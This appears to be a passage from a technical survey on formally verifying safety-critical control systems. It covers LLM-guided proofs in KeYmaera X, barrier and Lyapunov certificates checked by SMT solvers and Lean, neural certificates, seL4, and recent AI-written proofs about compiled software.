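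The tool works backwards from the end of the game, finding at each point the condition that must hold for the rest of the game to go well. It can calculate this condition directly for a simple assignment. For loops, differential equations and free choices, GPT-5 guesses the condition, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks the guess. If the check fails, GPT-5 can use the full proof loop if the guess seems correct but hard to prove, or revise an earlier guess that may have caused the problem.

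The tool produced verified policies for four of the five systems, with four runs and a $10 limit per case. An earlier tool for the same task produced none. The reactor and the oscillators each cost $0.7 and took less than seven minutes, while the train cost $5.5 and took 41 minutes. Without the option to backtrack or use the full proof loop, the tool succeeded only on the reactor and the oscillators.

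In another test, Kabra and colleagues removed the initial analysis and planning step. The tool then produced three verified policies, but one was not what the user had requested. KeYmaera X could confirm that this policy was safe, but not that it followed the user's description.

When GPT-5 had to find the starting condition for the coolant system itself, it used up its whole budget without success. The condition is long and complicated. It must ensure that enough time and coolant remain to absorb the required heat, and the calculation depends on whether the temperature difference is growing or shrinking. In the verification experiment, people wrote this condition and GPT-5 proved the theorem in under an hour, so for this system, at least, finding the condition was harder than proving the theorem.

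### What five successes support

KeYmaera X checked every proof, so these results are strong evidence that an LLM can do work that used to need an expert in this logic.

It is much less clear how widely the success extends. Kabra and colleagues chose the five cases and wrote the models and theorems themselves. They also developed the method on these cases, adding the summaries after the simpler agent had failed on three of them. The instructions contain nothing specific to any of the systems, but the team did not test the finished method on a separate set of problems. It might work less well on a new machine.

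Some of the theorems are also easier to prove than the systems they describe would suggest. In the oscillator game, Angel can set all positions and velocities to zero, after which nothing moves. The train's starting condition is the braking car's v² < 2bD with different variable names. Air resistance and the air brakes only slow the train further, so the proof doesn't need to rely on them. GPT-5 still contributed something useful, because existing automation failed on both theorems. But neither proof shows that GPT-5 could handle a system in which every simple strategy fails.

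The nonlinear problems that Mitsch and colleagues use would make a good wider test. KeYmaera X's automation did not solve 56 of the 141 problems, and the set has not changed since 2020, so nobody selected them to suit an LLM. But some of the proof scripts for these problems are public, and a model could have been trained on them.

The experiment also no longer shows what the best models can do. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, and a score of five out of five leaves no room to measure the improvement. Harder cases would be more informative, especially ones where the model must also find the starting conditions.

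### What a failed search tells an engineer

In the predator and prey case, the first batch used up its $12 without finding a proof. The second batch proved the same theorem for $3.6. An engineer who had stopped after the first batch might have wrongly concluded that the design was unsafe.

A failed proof search is weak evidence against a design. Mitsch and Platzer explain that when KeYmaera X stops with an unproved goal, either the model is wrong or the prover needs more guidance. Spending more money on the search helps if the prover needs guidance, but it can never show that the model is wrong.

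A counterexample can quickly show an engineer that an assumption is missing. Suppose the engineer forgets to assume that a braking car starts far enough from an obstacle. KeYmaera X has a tool that looks for values that satisfy all of a goal's assumptions but not its conclusion. It might return a speed of v = 20 m/s, a braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s² and a distance to the obstacle of D = 10 m. The car would then need 40 metres to stop but have only 10.

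But a counterexample may refute only a step in the proof. The car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from the obstacle rules out D ≥ 0 as an invariant, but it does not show that the design is unsafe, because a car that starts safely and follows the acceleration rule never reaches that state. Before changing the design, the engineer has to check whether the machine can reach the state in the counterexample.

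Kabra and colleagues tell the LLM to use counterexamples in a similar way. If the arithmetic at the end of a branch fails, the LLM should look for values that break the goal and use them to correct the invariant. When it finds none, the unproved goals can still show the engineer which part of the model to examine first, such as the air brakes if repeated runs get stuck there.

### Proofs in Lean and other provers

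Much of the follow-up work focuses on checking and reusing proofs. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) addresses reachability tools, which may give wrong answers because they are large programs that move forward in small time steps and use rounded arithmetic. In Qian and Platzer's method, the tool exports its calculation as a certificate that a separate program checks.

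For each short time step, the certificate contains an approximate solution and a margin of error. One of the paper's examples is x′ = x², with starting values z between 1 and 1.25 and a time step of 1/8. The proposed approximation is z + z²t, with a margin of ±0.125. The checker substitutes every function within the margin into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates. The results differ from the approximation by between −0.047 and +0.082, so they all lie inside the margin, and a theorem about differential equations guarantees that the true solution does too. The checker repeats this for every time step and confirms that each step begins where the previous one ended.

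Qian and Platzer wrote two certificate checkers, one in Lean and one in KeYmaera X, and obtained 17 certificates from three reachability tools. The Lean checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejection does not prove that the computed region is wrong, but these rejections led them to real errors. For the equation x′ = x², Flow* reported that x stays below a limit that one exact solution exceeds by about five parts in a hundred million. The software that JuliaReach uses to solve such equations also returned a range that excluded the true value. These errors are tiny, but the tools are supposed to guarantee that no reachable state lies outside the computed region.

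The choice of prover greatly affected speed. The Lean checker processed the longest certificate, which has 134,888 steps, in about half an hour. KeYmaera X took almost nine minutes for the first ten of those steps, and on most of the other problems it could not finish even one step. Much of Lean's speed comes from running the checker as compiled code, so the proof also relies on Lean's compiler being correct. The results cover at most 40 time units, so they complement proofs for unlimited time but do not replace them.

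OpenAI's GPT Astra helped write both checkers. Its involvement should not weaken the Lean version's guarantee, because Qian and Platzer have a Lean proof that this checker accepts only true safety statements. The proof builds on dLean, a formal version of differential dynamic logic inside Lean. Having the logic in Lean may also make it easier for LLMs to search for proofs about physical systems, because their training data contains far more Lean than KeYmaera X tactics.

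Other provers offer similar foundations. In work led from NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues built differential dynamic logic into PVS, a general-purpose prover (*Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, 2024). Users can combine the logic with PVS's existing mathematical libraries and prove results about whole classes of hybrid programs. HHL Prover, which runs in Isabelle and uses a related logic, proved 49 of 61 small examples in the comparison by Mitsch and colleagues.

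Engineers also change their designs, and redoing the proof after each change would cancel much of the effort an LLM saves. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) adds verified transformations to KeYmaera X that carry a proof from one model to another. An engineer might first verify a controller that reacts instantly to events, which is usually simpler, and then derive the proof for one that checks its sensors at intervals, like the braking car's. The transformations required new axioms in the kernel, which slightly enlarged the trusted base.

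A recent proof about real driving software shows how much can depend on the form of the model. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the part of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, that steers a car along a planned path. Ishii's first model followed Autoware closely and used sines, cosines and tangents to describe the car's direction, which made its properties difficult to prove in KeYmaera X. Ishii therefore adapted an existing model of a ground robot, which describes where the next target point lies relative to the car:

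x′ = v(ky − 1)

y′ = −vkx

Here v is the car's speed and k is the curvature of its path, and the model no longer contains trigonometric functions. It also allows any steering and acceleration within set limits, instead of following Autoware's detailed control rules. With these changes, Ishii could prove that the car reaches the target point within a stated margin. In Kabra and colleagues' experiments, people had already put the models into a workable form, so GPT-5 did not have to find a simplification like Ishii's or judge whether the simpler model still covered everything the real controller might do.

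## Certificates of safety for continuous dynamics and neural controllers

For many continuous systems, a single function of the state can supply the invariant needed for a proof. The proof then consists of showing that the function satisfies a few inequalities. An LLM or a neural network can propose the function, and a separate tool can check the inequalities.

A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

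- B ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B never increases while the system runs.

A run that starts with B ≤ 0 can then never reach an unsafe state. For a system x′ = f(x), the last condition is, by the chain rule, ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 for every state x. The invariant of the braking car gives such a certificate, B = v² − 2bD, for as long as the car brakes.

A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. It is zero at a rest point and positive everywhere else. If V never increases as the system moves, a system that starts close to the rest point stays close to it. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the rest point, the system also settles there.

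### A damped oscillator

A weight on a spring with friction has position x and speed y, and moves according to

x′ = y and y′ = −x − y.

Suppose it starts somewhere in the disc x² + y² ≤ 1/4, and that x ≥ 2 is unsafe. A natural candidate is B = x² + y² − 1. It is at most −3/4 at the start and at least 3 in the unsafe states. Its rate of change is

2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y²,

which is never positive, so the proof closes.

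If a fault turns the friction term −y into +0.1y, the mechanism feeds energy into the motion. The rate of change of B becomes +0.2y², so B rises whenever the weight moves, and the certificate fails. No other certificate can work, because the system is now unsafe. A weight released at rest from x = 1/2 swings past x = 2 after about 31 time units.

A certificate can also fail for a safe system. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant in which B must strictly decrease wherever B = 0, with no restriction on its rate elsewhere. The original oscillator's B fails this version at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where y and the rate of B are both zero. The variant needs the strict inequality. If x′ = 1 and B = x³, for example, the rate of B is zero at x = 0, yet x still passes into the region where B is positive.

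Adding the term xy repairs the oscillator's certificate. The function V = x² + xy + y² changes at rate −V, so B = V − 1 falls at rate 1 wherever B = 0. B is at most −5/8 in the initial states and at least 2 in the unsafe states. V is also a Lyapunov function, so the weight settles at the centre.

### Propose, check, repair

An SMT solver can find the flaw in the first candidate. Given the negated condition, "find x and y such that x² + y² = 1 and −2y² ≥ 0", it returns the point (1, 0). An LLM given this point might add the xy term. The solver then shows that no such point exists for the new candidate, which proves the condition.

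Taheri and colleagues built a loop of three LLM agents around this kind of check. The first searches a database of solved problems for a similar system. The second proposes B and, if the system has a control input, a formula for the controller. The third tests the proposal at 5,000 sampled points to reject bad candidates with little computation, and then calls an SMT solver. After a failure, the LLM first adjusts the coefficients and later changes the terms, with up to four refinements in each of five rounds.

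BarrierBench contains 100 systems with one to eight variables, 68 of which also need a controller. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, solved 41 with a single prompt and 90 with the full loop. GPT-4o solved 17 with a single prompt and 46 with the full loop. Using the database, Claude solved 49 of its 90 systems on the first attempt.

Many of these systems are easier than their number of variables suggests. In one example, every time step shrinks the distance from the origin by a factor of 100. In another, the controller acts directly on all four variables, with no limit on its strength. If the first variable were a position and the second its speed, this controller could change the position directly, regardless of the speed, which no motor can do. When a solver cannot handle functions such as sine, the agents replace them with polynomial approximations. A proof about the approximation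 is not guaranteed to hold for the original system unless it accounts for the approximation error.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept only 32 of the 100 systems for its own benchmark. It dropped 54 as too simple, for example because the controller cancels the difficult terms or the extra variables have no real influence. Those 54 include all nine systems with five or more variables.

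### Adding Lean to the SMT solvers

LLM2Cert, released in October 2026, uses OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol to propose certificates and to write Lean proofs for conditions that the SMT solvers cannot settle. Its benchmark has 105 systems: 80 from the literature, 11 harder variants of known systems, and 14 new ones with five to ten variables. About half the tasks concern safety, and the rest stability or regions that the system never leaves.

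One of the safety tasks resembles the oscillator, with a cosine in the friction term and a controller that must stay within limits. The LLM proposed a controller and the unit circle as the barrier. SMT solvers quickly proved three of the four resulting conditions: the controller respects its limits, the initial states lie inside the circle, and the unsafe states lie outside. The fourth condition, that the system moves inwards everywhere on the circle, contains the cosine. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal needs bounds on the variables, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. The LLM then wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

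The full method verified 81 of the 105 systems:

| Method | Literature (80) | Harder variants (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full LLM2Cert | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

Cao and colleagues reconstructed the first row from the full run by counting the successes that needed no feedback, so those proposals had both kinds of checker available. That explains how the first row can beat the two below it, and it suggests that the combination of checkers matters as much as the repair loop.

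Cao and colleagues reran the SMT solvers and Lean separately on the 81 successful certificates, with a limit of 15 minutes per condition. The SMT solvers verified all 41 polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 that contain functions such as sines. Lean verified 34 of those 40 and took more than ten minutes for a typical system. In the full run, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions and Lean settled 43. Lean's kernel also checked the general theorems by which the conditions imply safety or stability, but the SMT solvers remain in the trusted base.

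The LLM repaired one of 26 Lean proofs when the only feedback was that the proof had failed. It repaired 17 with Lean's error messages, and 21 when those messages were also sorted and matched to relevant lemmas.

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of them supports. Together, they solved 19 under their own conditions, which may ignore a small region around the rest point or tolerate small numerical errors. Only 11 of those results satisfied the exact conditions. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 but missed two that an earlier tool had solved. At least 16 of its 24 failures on the full benchmark reached a time limit.

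### Neural networks as certificates and controllers

LLM2Cert produces formulas that a person can read, whereas a neural certificate is a neural network that computes B from the state. Networks can approximate any continuous function, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the form of B in advance. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers train the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states and then verify it over the whole state space.

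A neural controller enters the conditions through the equations of motion. Suppose the oscillator has no friction and a network supplies a braking force u(x, y), so that

y′ = −x + u(x, y).

The function x² + y² − 1 now changes at the rate 2y·u(x, y). This rate is never positive only if the force never acts in the direction of motion. The network's output must then be exactly zero where y = 0 and the motion reverses, which a trained network will almost never achieve.

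The other certificate, x² + xy + y² − 1, gives the network some room for error. If its output differs from −y by an amount e, the rate on the boundary is

−1 + (x + 2y)·e.

On that boundary, x + 2y stays between −2 and 2, so the certificate holds for every network whose output there differs from −y by less than 0.5. An engineer can therefore apply the certificate by proving this error bound, without understanding how the network works.

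Proving such limits takes the most computation. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SMT solvers cope badly with large networks. Its method divides the state space into small regions and, in each one, bounds the network's output and gradient with simple linear functions, working layer by layer. If the bounds are tight enough to prove the condition, the region is verified. Otherwise, the method splits it further. This approach verified larger networks than SMT-based tools could. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, it certified four of the eight systems it supports, and all four certificates held under the exact conditions.

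Vertovec and colleagues prove that some safe control input exists in every state, but not that the installed controller chooses it. Cao and colleagues check the certificate against a particular controller. An engineer needs this check before switching the machine on.

When a region never passes verification, the certificate may be wrong or the limits may be too loose. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) presents a method that can also prove a certificate wrong, so developers know to retrain the network instead of running the verifier for longer. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) use a monitor that checks the certificate while the machine runs, and only in the region the machine could reach next rather than the whole state space. This takes much less computation, but it guarantees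 safety only for a short time ahead, and an engineer may discover a faulty certificate only once the machine is in operation.

### Random disturbances

Random disturbances can make B rise, so the condition has to apply to its expected value. If B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial value of B. For the same reason, a gambler who brings $1 to a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding $10.

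If random jolts change the oscillator's speed with a variance of 0.001 per time unit, they add at most 0.001 per time unit to the expected value of V = x² + xy + y². V starts at 3/8 or less and is at least 3 in the unsafe states, where x ≥ 2, so the probability of reaching them within 100 time units is at most (0.375 + 0.1)/3, or about 16%. This bound is very loose. Using V¹⁰ as the certificate for the same system lowers it to about one in a billion, because the starting value is then at most (1/8)¹⁰ of its minimum in the unsafe states and the jolts add almost nothing.

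The one-in-a-billion figure, like the collision bound for icy roads, is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities, in this case those of large jolts. It also holds only for a limited time, because jolts that continue forever will eventually push the weight past any threshold. An LLM could plausibly suggest a trick like the tenth power, but BarrierBench includes no random systems, and Cao and colleagues leave them to future work.

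### The largest systems so far

Sampling ten points per variable requires 100 points for the two-variable oscillator and 10 billion for a system with ten variables. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) measured how certification methods scale with the number of variables in a model of interacting populations. FOSSIL 2.0, an established tool that trains neural certificates and checks them with SMT solvers, took 48 seconds with two variables and did not finish within 12 hours with three. A method based on dense sampling also succeeded only with two variables, and it ran out of memory with 50. Alavi and colleagues' own method certified a 100-variable system in ten seconds with 107 simulator queries.

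The method applies only to monotone systems, in which raising one variable now never lowers any variable later. Motorway traffic is an example, since extra cars on one stretch never lead to fewer cars on another. The unsafe states must also be ones in which some quantity is too high. Checking a whole box of states then requires looking only at its extreme corners, because every other state in the box lies between them.

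With this method, Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic model with 1,000 variables in nine minutes. They also certified a network of 13,659 oscillators, connected like a test model of a power grid, in 13 minutes. For the oscillators, they trained a neural controller together with its certificate. This network seems to be the largest system with a published neural certificate. But every oscillator in it has its own control input, which is far more control than a grid operator has.

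The small oscillator in this section is not monotone, because a larger x makes y fall. Alavi and colleagues argue that their restriction to monotone systems is a minor limitation, since every system fits inside a larger monotone one. For the oscillator, the usual way to build this larger system tracks an upper and a lower limit for both x and y, and the gap between those limits eventually grows by a factor of about 1.9 per time unit. The larger system is therefore unsafe even though the real weight comes to rest, so it cannot be used to prove the oscillator safe.

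The method also assumes monotonicity, which its simulator queries cannot establish. If the assumption is false, training can still finish with a perfect score, but the resulting certificate proves nothing about the system. For systems without such a special structure, the results of LLM2Cert, which succeeded on eight of 14 systems with five to ten variables, are a better guide to what is possible.

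### When certificates for parts combine

Engineers can keep each check small by certifying components separately. Suppose two machines each return to zero on their own but disturb each other with strength c:

x₁′ = −x₁ + c·x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂ + c·x₁.

The guarantee for each machine is that its variable stays between −1 and 1, assuming the other's does too. When x₁ reaches 1, its rate of change is at most −1 + c, so if c is below 1, x₁ starts to decrease. The two proofs can rely on each other because both assumptions hold until a variable leaves its range, so neither variable can leave first, and both can't leave at the same moment. With c = 1.1 the argument fails, and the variables can grow without bound, by about 10% per time unit.

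This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which also underlies the component contracts in AGREE. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), an ARIA-funded paper, gives a general rule for it. The rule requires that the guarantees of all the components, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply each component's own assumptions. The paper extends this rule to Lyapunov functions, where each component needs enough stability in reserve to absorb the disturbances it receives. In the example, the reserve is 1 and the disturbance is c. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves practical tools to later work.

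Limits on every component can be stricter than necessary, because one component may safely rise while another falls. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) therefore trains one neural certificate per component and adds them up. The sum is a certificate for the whole system if a matrix built from the connections between components meets a condition that a computer can check. Only the components have to be monotone, so in principle many systems like the damped oscillator can be verified again. The theorem covers dangers in which every component is in its own unsafe range at the same time. If a single overloaded line can endanger a grid, the engineer needs a separate certificate for each line.

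Certificates can also carry over from one system to another. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) reuse both controllers and certificates between groups of robots, or platoons of vehicles, whose members are connected in matching ways. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for systems with delays, which lets a certificate for a small system serve a larger one. A fleet operator could then add trucks to a platoon without training a new certificate, as long as each new truck behaves like the ones in the original proof, which a truck with worn brakes does not.

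## Proving the control software itself

A certificate describes a control law written with exact numbers, but a truck's controller is a compiled program. A programmer has to turn the law into code, and a compiler turns the code into machine instructions. An error at either step can make the controller dangerous even if the law is safe.

The braking car's acceleration test contains v². Suppose the programmer works in centimetres and stores the square in a 16-bit variable, which holds whole numbers up to 65,535 and then starts again from zero. At 20 m/s the speed is 2,000 cm/s and its square is 4,000,000, which the variable stores as 2,304. If the rest of the calculation is right, the program calculates a required distance of 2.8 metres instead of 42.8 and lets the car accelerate when it is three metres from a wall. The theorem about the braking car is still true, but this program does not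 carry out the theorem's test.

In February 1991 a numerical error caused an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia to miss a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The software counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a binary approximation of 0.1 that was too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours of operation the result was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

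### The seL4 kernel and a helicopter under attack

The best-known verified program from before AI is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which memory. If the kernel is correct, a fault in a car's entertainment software cannot overwrite the brake controller's memory. A team in Australia finished the first proof in 2009. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, which comes to 23 lines of proof and about half a working day per line of code.

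The proof shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. By the team's account, designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about nine times as much effort. Nearly half of the proof effort went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began, and the proof work found 144 more. The theorem held only if the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor.

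From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether verified code helps protect real vehicles from hackers, using a small quadcopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and several ground vehicles. At the start, a team of professional hackers could take over the quadcopter remotely. The engineers then moved critical software onto seL4 or rewrote it in languages that rule out memory errors, and the hackers tried again. In a 2015 test on Little Bird, the hackers started with control of the part of the computer system that ran the camera, but they could not reach the rest in the six weeks they were given. In a later demonstration, the helicopter kept flying when it was attacked in flight.

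The kernel's proof covers the separation between the camera software and everything else, which the hackers had to defeat. It does not cover the helicopter's motion. If the flight-control program had contained the 16-bit mistake, seL4 would still have protected the program from interference by other software, but the mistake would have remained.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

For years after seL4, such proofs took so much work that people wrote them only for kernels, compilers and cryptography. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this, and two results from autumn 2026 are the best evidence so far that it has.

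The first came from Anthropic and Theorem, a company that works on software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on widely used software. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random data to a library and waits for something to break. Each one therefore already defines an entry point into the library and the kind of input it accepts, and the team converted 239 of these tests into statements of the form

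for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally,

where a normal exit means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the proof covers them all.

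This method largely avoids the problem of writing specifications, because developers had already written the tests and the conversion is automatic. But the resulting specification is weak. The braking program with the 16-bit square would satisfy it, because the square wraps around without raising an error and the program exits normally with the wrong answer.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary (a compiled program) with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and some others were logic errors.

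Two smaller experiments in the same project went beyond ruling out crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the exceptions were known edge cases. Such a comparison would be harder for a brake controller, because the formal description would have to be checked against a car rather than another program.

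OpenNET's account gives no figures for computing costs or human hours. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's report, including Nickolai Zeldovich, an MIT professor whose group had built verified file systems by hand. Claude wrote the proofs, but some of the field's most experienced specialists set up the problem.

The theorem applies to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running in a modelled Linux environment. According to OpenNET, the proofs leave out threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and faulty hardware, among other things. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with dynamic linking. A user who recompiles a library for a laptop gets the bug fixes, but the theorem doesn't cover the recompiled binary.

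Some of these restrictions matter less in a vehicle than on a laptop. Engineers usually build a controller's software as one fixed binary with no dynamic linking, and they know which processor it will run on. The messages it handles are far shorter than 64 MB. A no-crash proof for the code that decodes messages from a car's internal network or a GPS receiver looks like a modest step beyond what Claude has already done.

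### Signal, from protocol to machine code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on 10 November 2026, proves much richer properties of a single piece of software. The target was libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe four parts to the method:

- An agent writes specifications in Lean with guidance from people, who approve the result.
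- A formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set, defines what each machine instruction does.
- A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
- A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it establishes the approved specification.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the agents ran on a model called Gemini Carbon. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction descriptions that people have to trust.

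The proofs cover the handshake in which two phones agree on their first shared key, and the procedure that keeps changing the keys afterwards. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. Researchers had already proved such properties for protocols on paper, but Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

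The proofs are of two kinds. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key, while a computational proof lets the attacker try any feasible calculation and assumes only that certain mathematical problems are hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Only the symbolic proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, and only for the secrecy of the handshake.

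The verified program is also only a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not all of Signal's code. It sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The proof doesn't cover key generation, so if a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages even though all the theorems still held.

The work took four weeks. EconoTimes reports that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review, which is the closest published figure to a measure of human labour. It does not report how much computing the work required. Schock cites DeepMind's view that comparable tasks used to take expert teams years, which fits the history of seL4.

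The team also ran a version of the mutation test by putting two historical bugs back into test copies of the program. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy violates a symbolic security theorem. The specification is therefore strong enough to exclude these two bugs. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used only bugs that were already known.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' approach is a closer precedent for control software than the no-crash proofs are, because it links a high-level guarantee to individual machine instructions. A braking controller needs the same link. A proof in KeYmaera X shows that any controller that obeys the acceleration test is safe, and a second proof would have to show that the controller's binary obeys the test.

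### Under the proof

Verifying the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds a description of the processor. Every theorem about machine code depends on that description matching the chip. The description is manageable in size, and engineers can reuse it for every program on the same type of processor, so checking it carefully benefits many proofs.

A proof for one type of processor does not carry over to another. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that two security companies produced a similar proof for x86, the design used in most PCs and servers. They combined frontier AI models with expert guidance, starting in mid-September and publishing the proof at the end of October. The proof covers a complete run of one small program, including the start-up code of glibc, the standard C library on Linux.

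Much of the difficulty comes from the start-up code that runs before the programmer's own code. In a plain C program, this start-up code executes about ten times as many distinct instructions on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with a simpler library. For example, it calls a string-comparison function that has 14 instructions on RISC-V and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the team's processor. Choosing simple hardware and a simple library for a controller may save more proof effort than using a better AI model.

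Leip also lists the assumptions: the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, the operating system does not refuse requests for memory, and nothing from outside interferes with the program. The theorem even allows the program to get stuck or crash during start-up, as long as it behaves correctly once it reaches the main code. That is reasonable for a program whose crash harms nobody. But the theorem would still hold if a brake controller restarted on the motorway and got stuck, leaving the car without automatic braking.

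The software underneath a verified program can still have bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof covered the program but not the runtime. A proof about the whole binary would have had to cover the runtime too, which is a strong argument for the more laborious approach of Anthropic and DeepMind.

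The proof checker is the remaining piece of trusted software. Lean has several independently written kernels, and a cautious team can run the same proof through more than one. A false theorem would then be accepted only if every kernel used had a bug that let it through.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence from being told that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the phrase. In the examples so far, "verified" can mean that a library does not crash on RISC-V, that a test program keeps messages secret if its keys are good, or that an x86 program behaves properly if it gets through start-up.

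### A controller never exits

Suppose a team wants to prove that the braking car's binary does its job. In every cycle n, the theorem would have to guarantee that

- the next decision comes at most 0.1 seconds after this one, and
- if the command is "accelerate", the car's true distance and speed pass the acceleration test.

This differs from the autumn's theorems in several ways. The first is that the program is supposed to run forever, whereas a fuzz test reads one input and exits. If the team treated the controller's stream of sensor readings as a single input, at 100 bytes per reading and ten readings a second, the input would exceed the 64 MB limit after about 18 hours and the guarantee would no longer apply. The natural solution is an invariant for the main loop, such as "all variables are within their ranges at the start of each cycle". Claude must have found many loop invariants to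 verify 123 libraries, so this looks like the easiest difference to overcome.

Deadlines are much harder to prove, because a formal description of RISC-V or AArch64 defines what each instruction computes, not how long it takes. The time depends on whether the data is already in fast memory, what ran just before, and which other programs need the processor. Suppose the car is 42.8 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, which is just enough distance to permit acceleration, and the next decision comes after one second instead of a tenth. By then the car is doing 22 m/s with 21.8 metres left, and it hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h, even though the program computed every number correctly and made no memory error. Engineers normally check such deadlines with separate tools that estimate the longest possible running time, and those tools need their own model of the processor. None of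 the AI-written proofs described here includes such a model.

Interrupts also cause errors that depend on timing. When a new radar reading arrives, the processor stops the main program, stores the reading and resumes. Suppose a small processor stores the distance in two bytes, and the distance changes from 512 to 511 centimetres after the main program has read the first byte but before it reads the second. The program combines the first byte of the old value with the second byte of the new one and gets 767, so the obstacle seems two and a half metres farther away than it is. A proof that assumes instructions run without interruption cannot detect this error.

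All the projects with published assumptions avoid this problem. Leip's model covers only single-threaded programs. OpenNET lists multithreading as a gap in the Anthropic proofs. Lean (2026) describes Kraken, another processor model, as intended for sequential software. The seL4 team faced the same difficulty and kept interrupts switched off in most of the kernel, checking for them at chosen points. A controller can do the same, but switching interrupts off delays the response to any that arrive in the meantime, which makes the deadline harder to meet.

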